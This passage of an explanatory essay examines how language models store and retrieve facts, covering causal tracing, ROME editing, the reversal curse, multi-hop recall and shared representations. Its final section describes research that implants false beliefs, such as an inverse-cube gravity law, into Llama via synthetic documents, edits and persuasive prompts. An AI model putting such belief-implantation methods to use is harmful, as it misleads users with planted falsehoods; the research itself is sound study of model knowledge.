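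Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact when the prompt is reworded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The last prompt could also continue with "France" or "the world", but the other two both call for Paris and still trace to different layers. These are only a few examples, but if the fact were stored in a single fixed layer, tracing should find the same layer each time.

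*Moir* (2026) reports that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also moved the trace's peak in a Qwen3 model from layer 8 to layer 14. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the layers with the strongest effects for a rule depended on the form in which the prompt expressed it. The model may store several versions of the rule, or it may store one version and need more processing to use it when the prompt takes some forms than others.

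### Tracing and editing disagree

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, using 652 facts from the CounterFact dataset, all of which the model completed correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing results with the success of ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues that rewrites a fact by editing one feed-forward block. They measured success as the increase in the probability of the false answer the edit was meant to insert, divided by the largest increase possible.

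At layer 6, where researchers usually apply ROME to this model, edits were slightly less successful when tracing had found a larger effect there (correlation −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8 percent.

The test is less decisive than these percentages make it look. ROME's average score was above 96 percent in every layer tested except the last, so scores differed little between facts, and tracing had little to predict. Scores on other measures varied more, but tracing still helped little. When Hase and colleagues scored edits on paraphrases of the prompt, the choice of layer explained 27.9 percent of the variation, and tracing explained another 2.4 percentage points. They got similar results with other editing methods and with GPT-2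 XL.

They also tried other kinds of edit. Tracing added at most 0.3 points when the edit erased a fact, even though knowing where a fact is should be especially useful for erasing it. Tracing added the most, 3.2 points, when the edit made the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is the situation that tracing creates.

One explanation, which Hase and colleagues favour, is that tracing finds where hidden states carry information about the answer, while editing finds where a change to the weights can alter the answer. An edit may work even where the fact isn't stored, so its success is weak evidence of the fact's location.

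Another possible explanation is that the model stores each fact redundantly, so an edit almost anywhere reaches one copy. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* reports several paths to one fact, which gives some support to this. But redundancy alone should make editing harder, because the unedited copies would still push the model toward the old answer. Hase and colleagues also separately examined 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. If widespread storage were hiding a relationship between tracing and editing success, it should have appeared for these facts, yet tracing added only 0.2 points.

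An edit may also override a fact without changing the weights that store it. If the stored fact adds 3 to Seattle's score and the edit adds 10 to Paris's, the model will answer "Paris" even though its record of Seattle is intact. Hase and colleagues put the idea this way: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They would find this surprising, because arbitrarily rearranging a model's layers badly damages it. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could store a fact, citing evidence that exchanging layers changes little. Both claims about rearranging layers could be true if only large rearrangements do much damage.

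Overriding seems the best explanation of why ROME works in so many layers, and it is compatible with the view that researchers learn different things from tracing and editing. They could test the overriding explanation by checking whether the original weights still raise Seattle's score after the edit. If they do, a successful edit isn't evidence that the edited weights ever held the fact.

Later work has made the mismatch look less universal. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because editing worked well over a much wider range of Dream's layers. These figures compare layers with one another, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing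 an individual fact helps predict how well an edit to that fact will work. A method can identify the layers where editing generally works well and still fail to predict the success of individual edits.

Niu and colleagues accept the mismatch but still think that understanding a model's mechanism can help to change its behaviour. They think the problem is that editing methods alter only feed-forward weights, and they say researchers need to study the whole circuit, including attention.

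### Do different phrasings use different neurons?

Dai and colleagues assumed that a fact's neurons stay the same when the wording changes. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on about 27,600 facts in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For example, "Suleiman I, who has the position of Shah" activated much the same neurons when "holds" replaced "has", but the same replacement changed the neurons for the politician Christoph Ahlhaus and the position of mayor.

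They found the set of neurons $N_i$ for each phrasing $i$ of a fact, then calculated what share of all these neurons appeared for more than one phrasing:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{|\{n : n \text{ is in more than one } N_i\}|}{|N_1 \cup N_2 \cup \dots \cup N_k|}$$

They called a fact inconsistent if this share was below 0.1. The term describes only the neurons, and the model may still give the same answer every time. The table shows the percentage of facts that three methods of finding neurons all classified as inconsistent. It also shows how well Chen and colleagues could erase a fact by setting the weights for one phrasing's neurons to zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

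| Model | Inconsistent facts | Consistent facts: erased for that phrasing / for others | Inconsistent facts: erased for that phrasing / for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.50 / 0.09 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55% | 0.33 / 0.34 | 0.36 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77% | 0.28 / 0.30 | 0.34 / 0.04 |

The percentages depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off calculated from the data, they were 53, 70 and 70, so the difference between the two Llama models disappeared. Even the "consistent" facts had average scores of only about 0.15 to 0.25, which means most of their neurons appeared for just one phrasing.

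But a low score doesn't rule out a shared store. Suppose a model uses the same four neurons to recall a fact from any of eight phrasings, plus a different ten to process the wording of each. The score is $4/(4 + 80)$, or about 0.05, and the fact counts as inconsistent. With only two phrasings, the score would be $4/(4 + 20)$, or about 0.17, and the same fact would count as consistent. Chen and colleagues' method can hide a shared core because it keeps the wording-specific neurons. Dai and colleagues removed those neurons, which assumes that a shared core exists.

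The erasure results are harder to explain in this way. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3, zeroing the neurons for one phrasing erased the answer to that phrasing about a third of the time but hardly affected the others. If those neurons had included a core that every phrasing needed, zeroing them should have erased the other answers too. However, the core might still work after losing a few neurons, even if the processing of a particular wording doesn't. Zeroing the neurons for every phrasing erased more answers to the other phrasings (a score of 0.40), but it also doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Because the damage was so broad, this result is little evidence of where any one fact is stored.

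Chen and colleagues propose instead that neurons correspond to queries rather than facts, and that attention selects the right neurons for each query. They tested this by weakening attention to the positions that received the most of it. The neurons for the current phrasing became much less active, while those for other phrasings changed little. This shows that attention helps activate the neurons, but it is weaker evidence that attention selects among them, because weakening attention also removes information that the feed-forward blocks normally receive.

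Their account fits the several-stores view, but if each phrasing has its own store, the account is close to Davies's memorised list. It would also have to explain how a model answers a question whose wording it has never seen. Shared neurons between similar phrasings could explain this, but then the number of stores depends on how much two stores must overlap to count as one.

### Can location show how many stores there are?

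A model could spread a fact over thousands of weights in ten layers and still have a single store, as long as every way of asking for the fact depends on the same weights. A computer file scattered across a disk is still one file in the same sense. Finding that a fact is distributed is therefore not evidence against the single-store view.

Two records can also share exactly the same weights. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix in a feed-forward block as a memory $W$ that turns a key $k$ into a value $v$. If two phrasings of a question produce keys $k_a$ and $k_b$ of length 1 at right angles to each other, the matrix

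$$W = v_a k_a^\top + v_b k_b^\top$$

returns $v_a$ for one phrasing and $v_b$ for the other. The first value could favour "Dublin" and the second "Cork". Someone could change either answer without affecting the other, even though both records may use every weight in the matrix.

Overlap between the weights doesn't show that there is one store. A complete lack of overlap would be good evidence of several stores, but only if the method could separate the weights that supply the answer from those that process the question. Neither tracing nor the search for neurons does this reliably.

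## Why can a fact be reached by one route and not by another?

Researchers who look for a fact in a trained model usually don't know which sentences the model learned it from. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem in *Physics of Language Models* by inventing all the facts and training small models on them from scratch.

### Memorised but out of reach

The researchers generated biographies of 100,000 imaginary people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, in that order. They trained a model with GPT-2's design and 124 million parameters only on these biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and asked it the same six questions about the other half.

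The model had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. Given the text leading up to an attribute, it predicted the attribute's first token more than 99 percent of the time. Yet it answered under 10 percent of the test questions. A model with 682 million parameters also failed, after reading each biography 1,350 times. What made a difference was the form of the training text:

| What the model read about each person | Test questions answered correctly |
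|---|---|
| One biography, standard order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five rewordings, standard order | 41% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five rewordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

People often cite this study as showing that a model needs to see a fact in several wordings. But changing only the order of the sentences helped more than changing only the words. To predict the next token, a model can use everything that comes before it. In the standard order, the employer always followed the name and four other attributes, so a model could fit the training text perfectly with

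$$p(\text{employer} \mid \text{name and four other attributes}) \approx 1, \qquad p(\text{employer} \mid \text{name}) \approx \text{chance}$$

Each question gives only the name. The birth date was the only attribute that always came straight after the name in the biographies. The model trained on single biographies got 33 percent of birth dates right, but averaged about 5 percent on the other five attributes.

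Allen-Zhu and Li also trained probes to read the attributes from hidden states at six points in each biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe identified the employer only about 2 percent of the time at earlier points, but nearly 100 percent of the time just before the employer's name. In the model trained on five shuffled rewordings of each biography, accuracy was nearly 100 percent from the first point, before the text had stated any attribute. The first model also couldn't answer questions about the employer, so its low early scores probably don't just mean that it looks up the employer only when it is about to state it.

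Variety seems to teach a model a general way of connecting facts to names. In five random shuffles of six sentences, a given sentence has a 40 percent chance of never coming first ($(5/6)^5$), so the best model must have answered many questions about attributes that had never come straight after the name. Adding 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each also raised accuracy on the original people from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although the text about those people hadn't changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect.

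This makes it harder to say how much the problem affects large models, which read varied text about many people. Including questions in the original training text also helps. A model given one biography per person reached 86.6 percent when that text included questions about half of the people, rather than the questions coming afterwards. Still, the experiment suggests a way to interpret the results of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. Allen-Zhu and Li's first model would pass that study's encoding test on nearly every fact, because the test supplies the passage that leads up to the answer. Some of the facts that frontier models fail to recall may therefore be ones they can reach only from the surrounding passage.

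The single-store view can easily accommodate this, because the question doesn't reach a second store that holds a different employer. But the stored fact is closer to an ability to continue a particular text than to the entry under a person's name that the single-store view tends to suggest.

### Facts that work in one direction

Even varied biographies name a person before giving the facts about them. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models trained on facts in one order can recall them in the other. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an older OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Thirty of the facts always appeared with the name first and another 30 with the description first, each in 30 paraphrases.

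| Order in training | Correct in the same direction | Correct in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

For the facts that put the name first, the researchers also found that the right name was no more probable after its description than a random name from the training set. This failure is more complete than most of those that Sok and colleagues corrected with a first-token hint, where the model often favored the right answer somewhat. Larger models did no better, and neither did models trained on other facts in both orders.

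GPT-4 can reason from "A is B" to "B is A" when the first statement is in the prompt, so the trouble seems to come from how training changes the weights. Berglund and colleagues suggest that when a model learns to predict B after A, the update adds information about B to its representation of A. That update doesn't reward the model for predicting A after B.

The memory matrix from the previous section shows how one-sided such a record can be. Suppose the model stores the fact as $W = v_B k_A^\top$, where $k_A$ is a key of length 1 for A and $v_B$ is a value that makes B more likely. If B's own key $k_B$ is at right angles to $k_A$, then

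$$W k_A = v_B, \qquad W k_B = v_B\,(k_A^\top k_B) = 0$$

The key for A retrieves B, but the key for B retrieves nothing. The matrix does contain the information needed to get from B back to A, because multiplying $v_B$ by the matrix's transpose gives a multiple of $k_A$, but a model has no step that performs this multiplication.

Later work showed that the curse depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 percent accuracy on a reversed task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, and 0 percent for Llama. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved results on reversed questions. But training a model to fill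 in blanks doesn't always make facts accessible. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model like BERT on their biography dataset, it learned to predict a masked word from its closest clue, such as a city from the state next to it, and often couldn't predict the word from the person's name.

It is also unclear how much the reversal curse affects facts that models learn in ordinary training. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified a parent 79 percent of the time. They then took the 1,573 child-parent pairs it had got right and asked it to name the child when given the parent. It succeeded at least once in ten attempts for 33 percent of the pairs. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the second test used only pairs from correct answers in the first. Most of the parents are also obscure, so the reverse question starts from a name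 that appears rarely in the training data. Smaller Llama models showed the same asymmetry.

GPT-5 shows a much smaller gap on the Wikipedia facts in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, but its training text probably gives many of these facts in both orders, so the result doesn't refute the original experiment. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the reversal curse persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens, because a few things account for most mentions and the rest appear too rarely to be described in both orders.

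In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025) claim more broadly that transformers fail to form globally consistent representations of entities. Allen-Zhu and Li's best model is a partial counterexample, since a probe could read all six of a person's attributes from its hidden states once the model had seen the person's name. The reversal curse is also weak evidence of inconsistency, because a model that gives every name the same low probability after "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" has a gap in its knowledge. It would hold conflicting beliefs only if it confidently named someone else.

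### When the second fact comes too late

Some questions require a model to recall two facts in sequence. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built a set of 82,020 such queries, including "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They tested six open-weight models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters and focused mainly on queries that a model failed despite answering both halves correctly. For example, a model might name John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" and Yoko Ono as his spouse, but fail to complete the combined query. They removed queries that a model could answer with a piece missing, such as "The spouse of Imagine is", because the model might have associated the song directly with Ono.

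To find out when each name became available, the researchers took a hidden state from one layer and inserted it into an unrelated prompt that asked the model to describe something. If the model then described John Lennon, the hidden state must have contained information that identified him. Separately, they blocked attention between the song title and the last word of the query to see when the necessary information moved between them. The table gives average layers across all the queries for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, and uses these names as examples.

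| Step | Correct queries | Failed queries |
|---|---|---|
| "John Lennon" is readable at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Critical information moves to "is" | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| "Yoko Ono" is readable at "is" | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Feed-forward blocks make the final answer their top prediction | 27.8 | 24.6 |

In a successful query, the model identifies the performer as John Lennon by about layer 9. Around layer 10, attention carries this result to the end of the query. The model retrieves Lennon's spouse there by layer 13 or 14, and the upper layers turn that into the next word.

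In a failed query, Lennon doesn't appear until about layer 12, but information starts moving to the last word at layer 7 or 8. The last word may therefore receive an unfinished representation of the performer. Even if Lennon's identity arrives later, it may come after the layers that could have supplied his spouse. "The spouse of John Lennon is" avoids this problem because his name is in the text, so every layer can use it.

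These averages come from different subsets of queries, since the method could read "John Lennon" in only 46 percent of cases. The delay also appeared in only four of the six models, and in one of those it was just 0.2 layers. In the other two models, the first name appeared slightly earlier in failed queries.

Biran and colleagues tested their explanation more directly by saving a hidden state from a later layer, running the same query again and inserting the saved state at an earlier layer. This "back-patching" corrected between 32 and 66 percent of the failures, depending on the model and the position. However, they counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs. If each pair had an independent 0.1 percent chance of producing the right answer by accident, 39 percent of failures would appear to be corrected. The pairs aren't independent,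 so accidents would be less common than that, and the successes clustered in particular layers. Inserting states from unrelated queries would show how many were accidental.

If the explanation is right, a model may need two copies of a fact. Lennon's marriage has to be available in the lower layers when the model must look it up first ("The birthplace of the spouse of John Lennon is") and in higher layers when the model must look it up second. Even if the two copies would agree perfectly, a model with only one would fail some questions. The architecture in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* needs only one copy because it passes over the same memory again.

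Written reasoning has a similar effect in an ordinary model. Once the model has written "John Lennon performed Imagine", his name is part of its input, so the model can process it from the first layer when predicting the next token. Biran and colleagues expect this to work far better than back-patching. Written reasoning could also help with a memorised biography, since a model could recite the text and then read the employer from it. For a reversed question, the model could think of candidate names and check each one in the direction it learned the fact. This may partly explain why thinking closed most of GPT-5's gap on reverse questions.

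### Recalling a fact and checking a statement

The routes described so far all end with the model producing an answer. Judging an answer that is already in the text may require different steps. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. They broke the model's hidden states down into features, patterns of activity that tend to appear with a recognisable concept, and measured how pairs of features affected attention.

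An attention head decides how much one position should draw on another by computing a score from their hidden states, $q$ and $k$. If each hidden state is a sum of features $u_i$ with strengths $a_i$ and $b_j$, the score is approximately

$$q^\top W k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \,(u_i^\top W u_j)$$

Each term shows how much one pair of features contributes.

In one example, the model had to choose the year World War II ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865. A "correct answer" feature was active on 1945, and a small set of attention heads used it to find the right option. The researchers could change the model's answer by suppressing the feature on 1945 and adding it to a wrong option, which shows that the model used a signal for correctness. The feature seemed to come from combining "1945" with "end of World War II", but the researchers couldn't trace the computation further.

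They also asked the model to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" They found no clear evidence that it recalled the colour of bananas and compared it with the one in the question, as they had expected. Some heads, which they call concordance heads, responded when the colour matched the fruit, and others, discordance heads, responded when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", apparently by detecting whether the numbers were the right distance apart.

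This is probably the experiment behind an account that MIT Technology Review published in January 2026. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* summarises that account as saying that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that "Bananas are yellow" is true. The published experiment doesn't show this, because it compared judging a true statement with judging a false one and included no prompt asking for the colour of a banana. It also found no clear evidence of a recall step, which is weaker than finding that there isn't one.

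In *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*, Jeffrey describes the comparison correctly but concludes that the model doesn't check claims against a unified representation of reality. The results for the two kinds of head don't support this. Pairing "banana" with "yellow" raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while pairing it with "red" did the opposite, so both kinds of head seem to respond to the same comparison.

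The number of stores depends more on where the connection between bananas and yellow comes from. The model might judge the colour using a connection in the attention weights $W$ and recall it using feed-forward weights, which would be two records of one fact. Or earlier layers might add "yellow" to the hidden state at "banana", and both recalling and judging might depend on this addition. Researchers could remove "yellow" from that hidden state and see whether the model loses both abilities or only one.

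Josh Batson, who worked on the attention study, thinks it is a mistake to expect a model to be coherent. He compares a model to a book that says on page five that pizza is the best food and on page 17 that pasta is. According to The Decoder, he sees no sense in asking "What does the book really think?"

Comparing a model to a book helps counter the assumption that some inner authority must stand behind every answer. But one page of a book doesn't help produce another, whereas a model computes all its answers with the same weights, and the same heads checked the banana and the sum. A model can also use one of its answers when it writes the next. How far its answers agree is therefore an empirical question, and it can be worth asking even about a book. If an encyclopedia gives the same date for an event on every page that mentions it, it is reasonable to say that the encyclopedia has a position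 on that date.

Different mechanisms can also depend on the same knowledge. Kamath and colleagues point out that a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without multiplying, because the answer is far too large. This doesn't imply that the person has two separate bodies of arithmetic knowledge.

### A channel that many tasks share

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude has a shared channel that lets different tasks use the same concepts. If every task had its own mechanism from beginning to end, a concept recalled for one task would be of little use for another. The paper borrows the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience, where it refers to a small part of the brain's activity that people can report and use for deliberate reasoning. Most of the brain's processing, such as adjusting posture,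 happens outside it.

Gurnee and colleagues developed a tool called the Jacobian lens to find this channel. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that the lens averages, over many contexts, the effect of internal activity on the model's eventual output. This identifies concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", even if it doesn't mention them. The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space, which occupies a band of intermediate layers.

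The lens selects for concepts that affect the model's output, so we would expect the model to be able to report what is in the J-space. It is more informative that the model can use the same concept in several ways. *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a summary of the findings, reports that once "France" is active there, Claude can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The summary also reports that J-space activity, although smaller in magnitude than other activity, affects how well the model performs tasks that need this flexibility.

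This is evidence against an extreme version of the several-stores view, in which each kind of request has a separate route from input to answer. Different requests can start from the same active concept. But the J-space holds only what is currently active, and the facts must still be in the weights. A shared representation of France doesn't guarantee that everything the model retrieves with it will be consistent, because different requests could use it to retrieve facts stored in different places.

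The result might also help explain failures on two-step questions. If "John Lennon" has to enter the shared channel before the model can look up his spouse, a name that arrives after the intermediate layers would be too late for the lookup. Researchers could test this by checking whether the name appears in the J-space more often when the model answers correctly.

Most of the evidence for the workspace comes from Anthropic's study of its own model, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), are neuroscientists who helped develop the original theory. They discussed Anthropic's study with one of its researchers while it was in progress, and the report changed partly in response to their questions.

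A model also does much of its work without the J-space. When researchers prevented Claude from using it, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost its more complex abilities. Researchers mostly compare access methods using simple facts of this kind, such as birth dates and capitals. Claude may therefore be able to answer two questions about the same date without using the J-space, the shared channel where it could notice a conflict between the answers.

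## When one fact is edited, does the change reach every way of asking?

Suppose someone changes a model's weights so that it places the Space Needle in Paris. If the model has a single store of facts, it should give the new answer however it is asked about the tower's location. If it has several, it should still give the old answer when a question draws on a store that wasn't edited. If it builds its picture of the world on demand, the new answer should become less likely as contexts grow less like the one used for the edit.

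### How ROME writes a new fact

ROME, the method by Meng and colleagues, edits the memory matrix $W$ that turns keys into values in a feed-forward block. Let the columns of $K$ be all the existing keys and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME assumes that training has brought $WK$ as close to $V$ as possible, in the sense of least squares, which implies

$$W K K^\top = V K^\top$$

The edit adds a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle and a value $v_*$ that leads to "Paris". The new matrix $\hat W$ has to return exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$ while keeping $\hat W K$ as close to $V$ as it can. Minimising the error under that condition gives

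$$\hat W K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

where the vector $\Lambda$ enforces the condition. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$, leaves

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The requirement $\hat W k_* = v_*$ determines $\Lambda$. The change to $W$ is a column multiplied by a row, which is what "rank one" means in the method's full name, Rank-One Model Editing. Nobody has a list of a model's keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text.

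The procedure finds $k_*$ by running the subject's name through the model after each of 50 short random openings and averaging the block's activations at the name's last token. It finds $v_*$ by searching for an output that makes the model continue "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris". The search also tries to preserve how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same procedure to Mamba, which isn't a transformer. This is possible because any linear transformation can serve as this kind of memory.

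The formula also determines how far an edit can spread. For any other key $k$, the block's output changes by

$$(\hat W - W)\,k = (v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The fraction is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that has nothing in common with it. Suppose $k_* = (1,1)$ and ordinary text uses the first direction more, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The key $(0,1)$ then gets 80 percent of the change and $(1,0)$ gets 20 percent, because ROME puts most of the change in the direction that ordinary text uses less, where it will disturb fewer other memories.

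The edit therefore directly affects only questions that produce a similar key. "The Space Needle's city is" probably does because it contains the name, but "Seattle's iconic landmark is" probably doesn't. Meng and colleagues say that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. This is a limitation of the editing method, so it doesn't show how the model stored the original fact.

### What should follow from moving the Space Needle

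Some consequences of the edit are clear, while others depend on how the tower came to be in Paris.

| Question | Answer after the edit | What the model needs besides the new location |
|---|---|---|
| What city is the Space Needle in? | Paris | Nothing |
| What country is it in? | France | The country Paris is in |
| What currency would a visitor use there? | The euro | The country and its currency |
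| Is it in Seattle? | No | The fact that a tower is in only one city |
| What towers are in Paris? | The list should include it | A link from Paris to the tower |
| Which world's fair was it built for? | Unclear | A history of the tower |

Meng and colleagues mostly tested the first kind of question. Across 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one for essentially all of the edited sentences and 96.4 percent of paraphrases. The edits mostly left answers about similar subjects unchanged. A constrained form of fine-tuning did almost as well on the edited sentences but succeeded on only 48.7 percent of paraphrases.

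In free writing, after an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, the model wrote that he worked with "a fellow physician" and was known for inventing the first vaccine. When constrained fine-tuning was used instead, it wrote about vaccines after one opening and about the discovery of radium after another. The same model's account was consistent after one kind of edit but not the other, so the model's storage alone can't explain the inconsistency.

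*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) tested whether editing one fact also changes other facts that must change with it. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber et al., 2024) cites this work as showing that edits to pretrained models often leave those other facts unchanged.

A model with a single store could also behave this way. It may have learned separately that the Space Needle is in Seattle and that it is in the United States. If it holds these as two entries in one store, changing one wouldn't change the other. Even if the model works out the country from the city, the edited layer may supply "Paris" too late for the layers that look up a city's country, as seems to happen in some two-step questions. The single-store view therefore makes a firmer prediction about different ways of asking for one fact than about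 conclusions drawn from it.

### Can a model revise its beliefs?

Hase and colleagues point out that philosophers have studied belief revision for decades without agreeing on a method. If someone learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, should they conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or something else? A test of editing needs a right answer, and this question may not have one.

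They also question whether current models have beliefs that anyone can edit. If a model simulates the many authors of its training text, as Andreas proposed, an isolated sentence such as "The Space Needle is in London" doesn't indicate whose beliefs should change. If the model is more like a database, there is no reason to expect it to be consistent unless its builders made it so. But training on human ratings rewards truthful and consistent answers to some extent, which may give a model beliefs of its own.

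Even if a model keeps its facts in a single store, it may never have learned to revise them. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text, and later training uses a fixed set of ratings, so neither requires the model to take in a new fact and adjust related ones. A few steps of training on "Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter*" might only make that continuation more likely. There is some evidence that models can do better, because they sometimes rely more on training data that has proved informative. But a single store doesn't seem to be enough, since updating its contents also requires a procedure.

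It is also unclear how to edit a degree of belief. A model could express 80 percent confidence by giving "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 0.8, or by always writing "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". An edit could change that probability without changing the stated confidence.

### Comparing an edit with an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues needed correct answers to test a model against, so they invented a world based on facts from Wikidata, a public database. In this world, a person's place of study affected their likely occupation, and their birthplace affected their likely citizenship. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on 204 million tokens about this world, and it memorised more than 90 percent of the 100,000 basic facts.

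They compared it with a Bayesian reasoner, which assigns probabilities to facts and updates them according to the rules of probability. For a person's occupation, the reasoner calculates

$$p(\text{occupation} \mid \text{person}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{occupation} \mid \text{school})\; p(\text{school} \mid \text{person})$$

One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's school to San Salvador University. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 percent of people from there are politicians, compared with 10 percent from her old school. If the edit makes the new school 95 percent likely and the old one 5 percent likely, the probability that she is a politician becomes $0.95 \times 0.70 + 0.05 \times 0.10$, or 67 percent.

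The researchers edited the model with rank-one changes to its feed-forward matrices. The table covers edits that should also have changed a second fact about the same person or thing, and shows how often the edited model's top answer matched the reasoner's.

| Fact tested | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The second fact, such as occupation | 97% | 1% |
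| The same kind of fact about someone else | 91% | 90% |

The edit had almost none of the effect it should have had on the second fact. But the standard is demanding, because the training text also stated people's occupations directly. Someone who had often read that Coates was a film producer wouldn't usually change their mind on learning that she went to a different university. The Bayesian reasoner's answer does change, because Hase and colleagues built in the rule that occupation depends on education, an advantage they acknowledge. To match it, the model would have had to learn the rule from the text and then give it more weight than the occupation it had memorised.

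Another test is closer to asking for the same fact in two ways. After the Coates edit, the model gave the new university a high probability but didn't rate the statement "Grace Stone Coates educated at San Salvador University" as true. Across all edits, the average error on this kind of test rose from 0.40 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the error was already large before the edits, and Hase and colleagues think this small model never learned what terms like "true" and "not" mean. It may have had no working method of judging statements for an edit to change.

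### Implanting facts with documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts of four kinds in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They wanted to test "belief depth", their term for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training.

| Kind of fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
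| Event before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

For each fact, they wrote a description of a world in which it was true, including background and implications. They then compared three ways of implanting it:

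- **Prompting:** Another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation), and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **AlphaEdit:** This newer relative of ROME also links a subject's key to a new value. The researchers broke the description into single-sentence claims and edited in each one.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning:** Another model wrote 40,000 documents consistent with the false fact, such as news articles and textbook passages. Llama then trained on these together with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

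One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model would use it without being asked about it directly, the researchers gave the model tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked about indirect consequences, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries, and for rough estimates, such as what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the true fact or the false one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

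Prompting and document training usually led the model to use the false facts, except for the egregious ones, while AlphaEdit mostly failed to do so. The documents were all in English, but the models trained on them gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. This suggests the training changed something the languages share, though that need not be a common store of facts.

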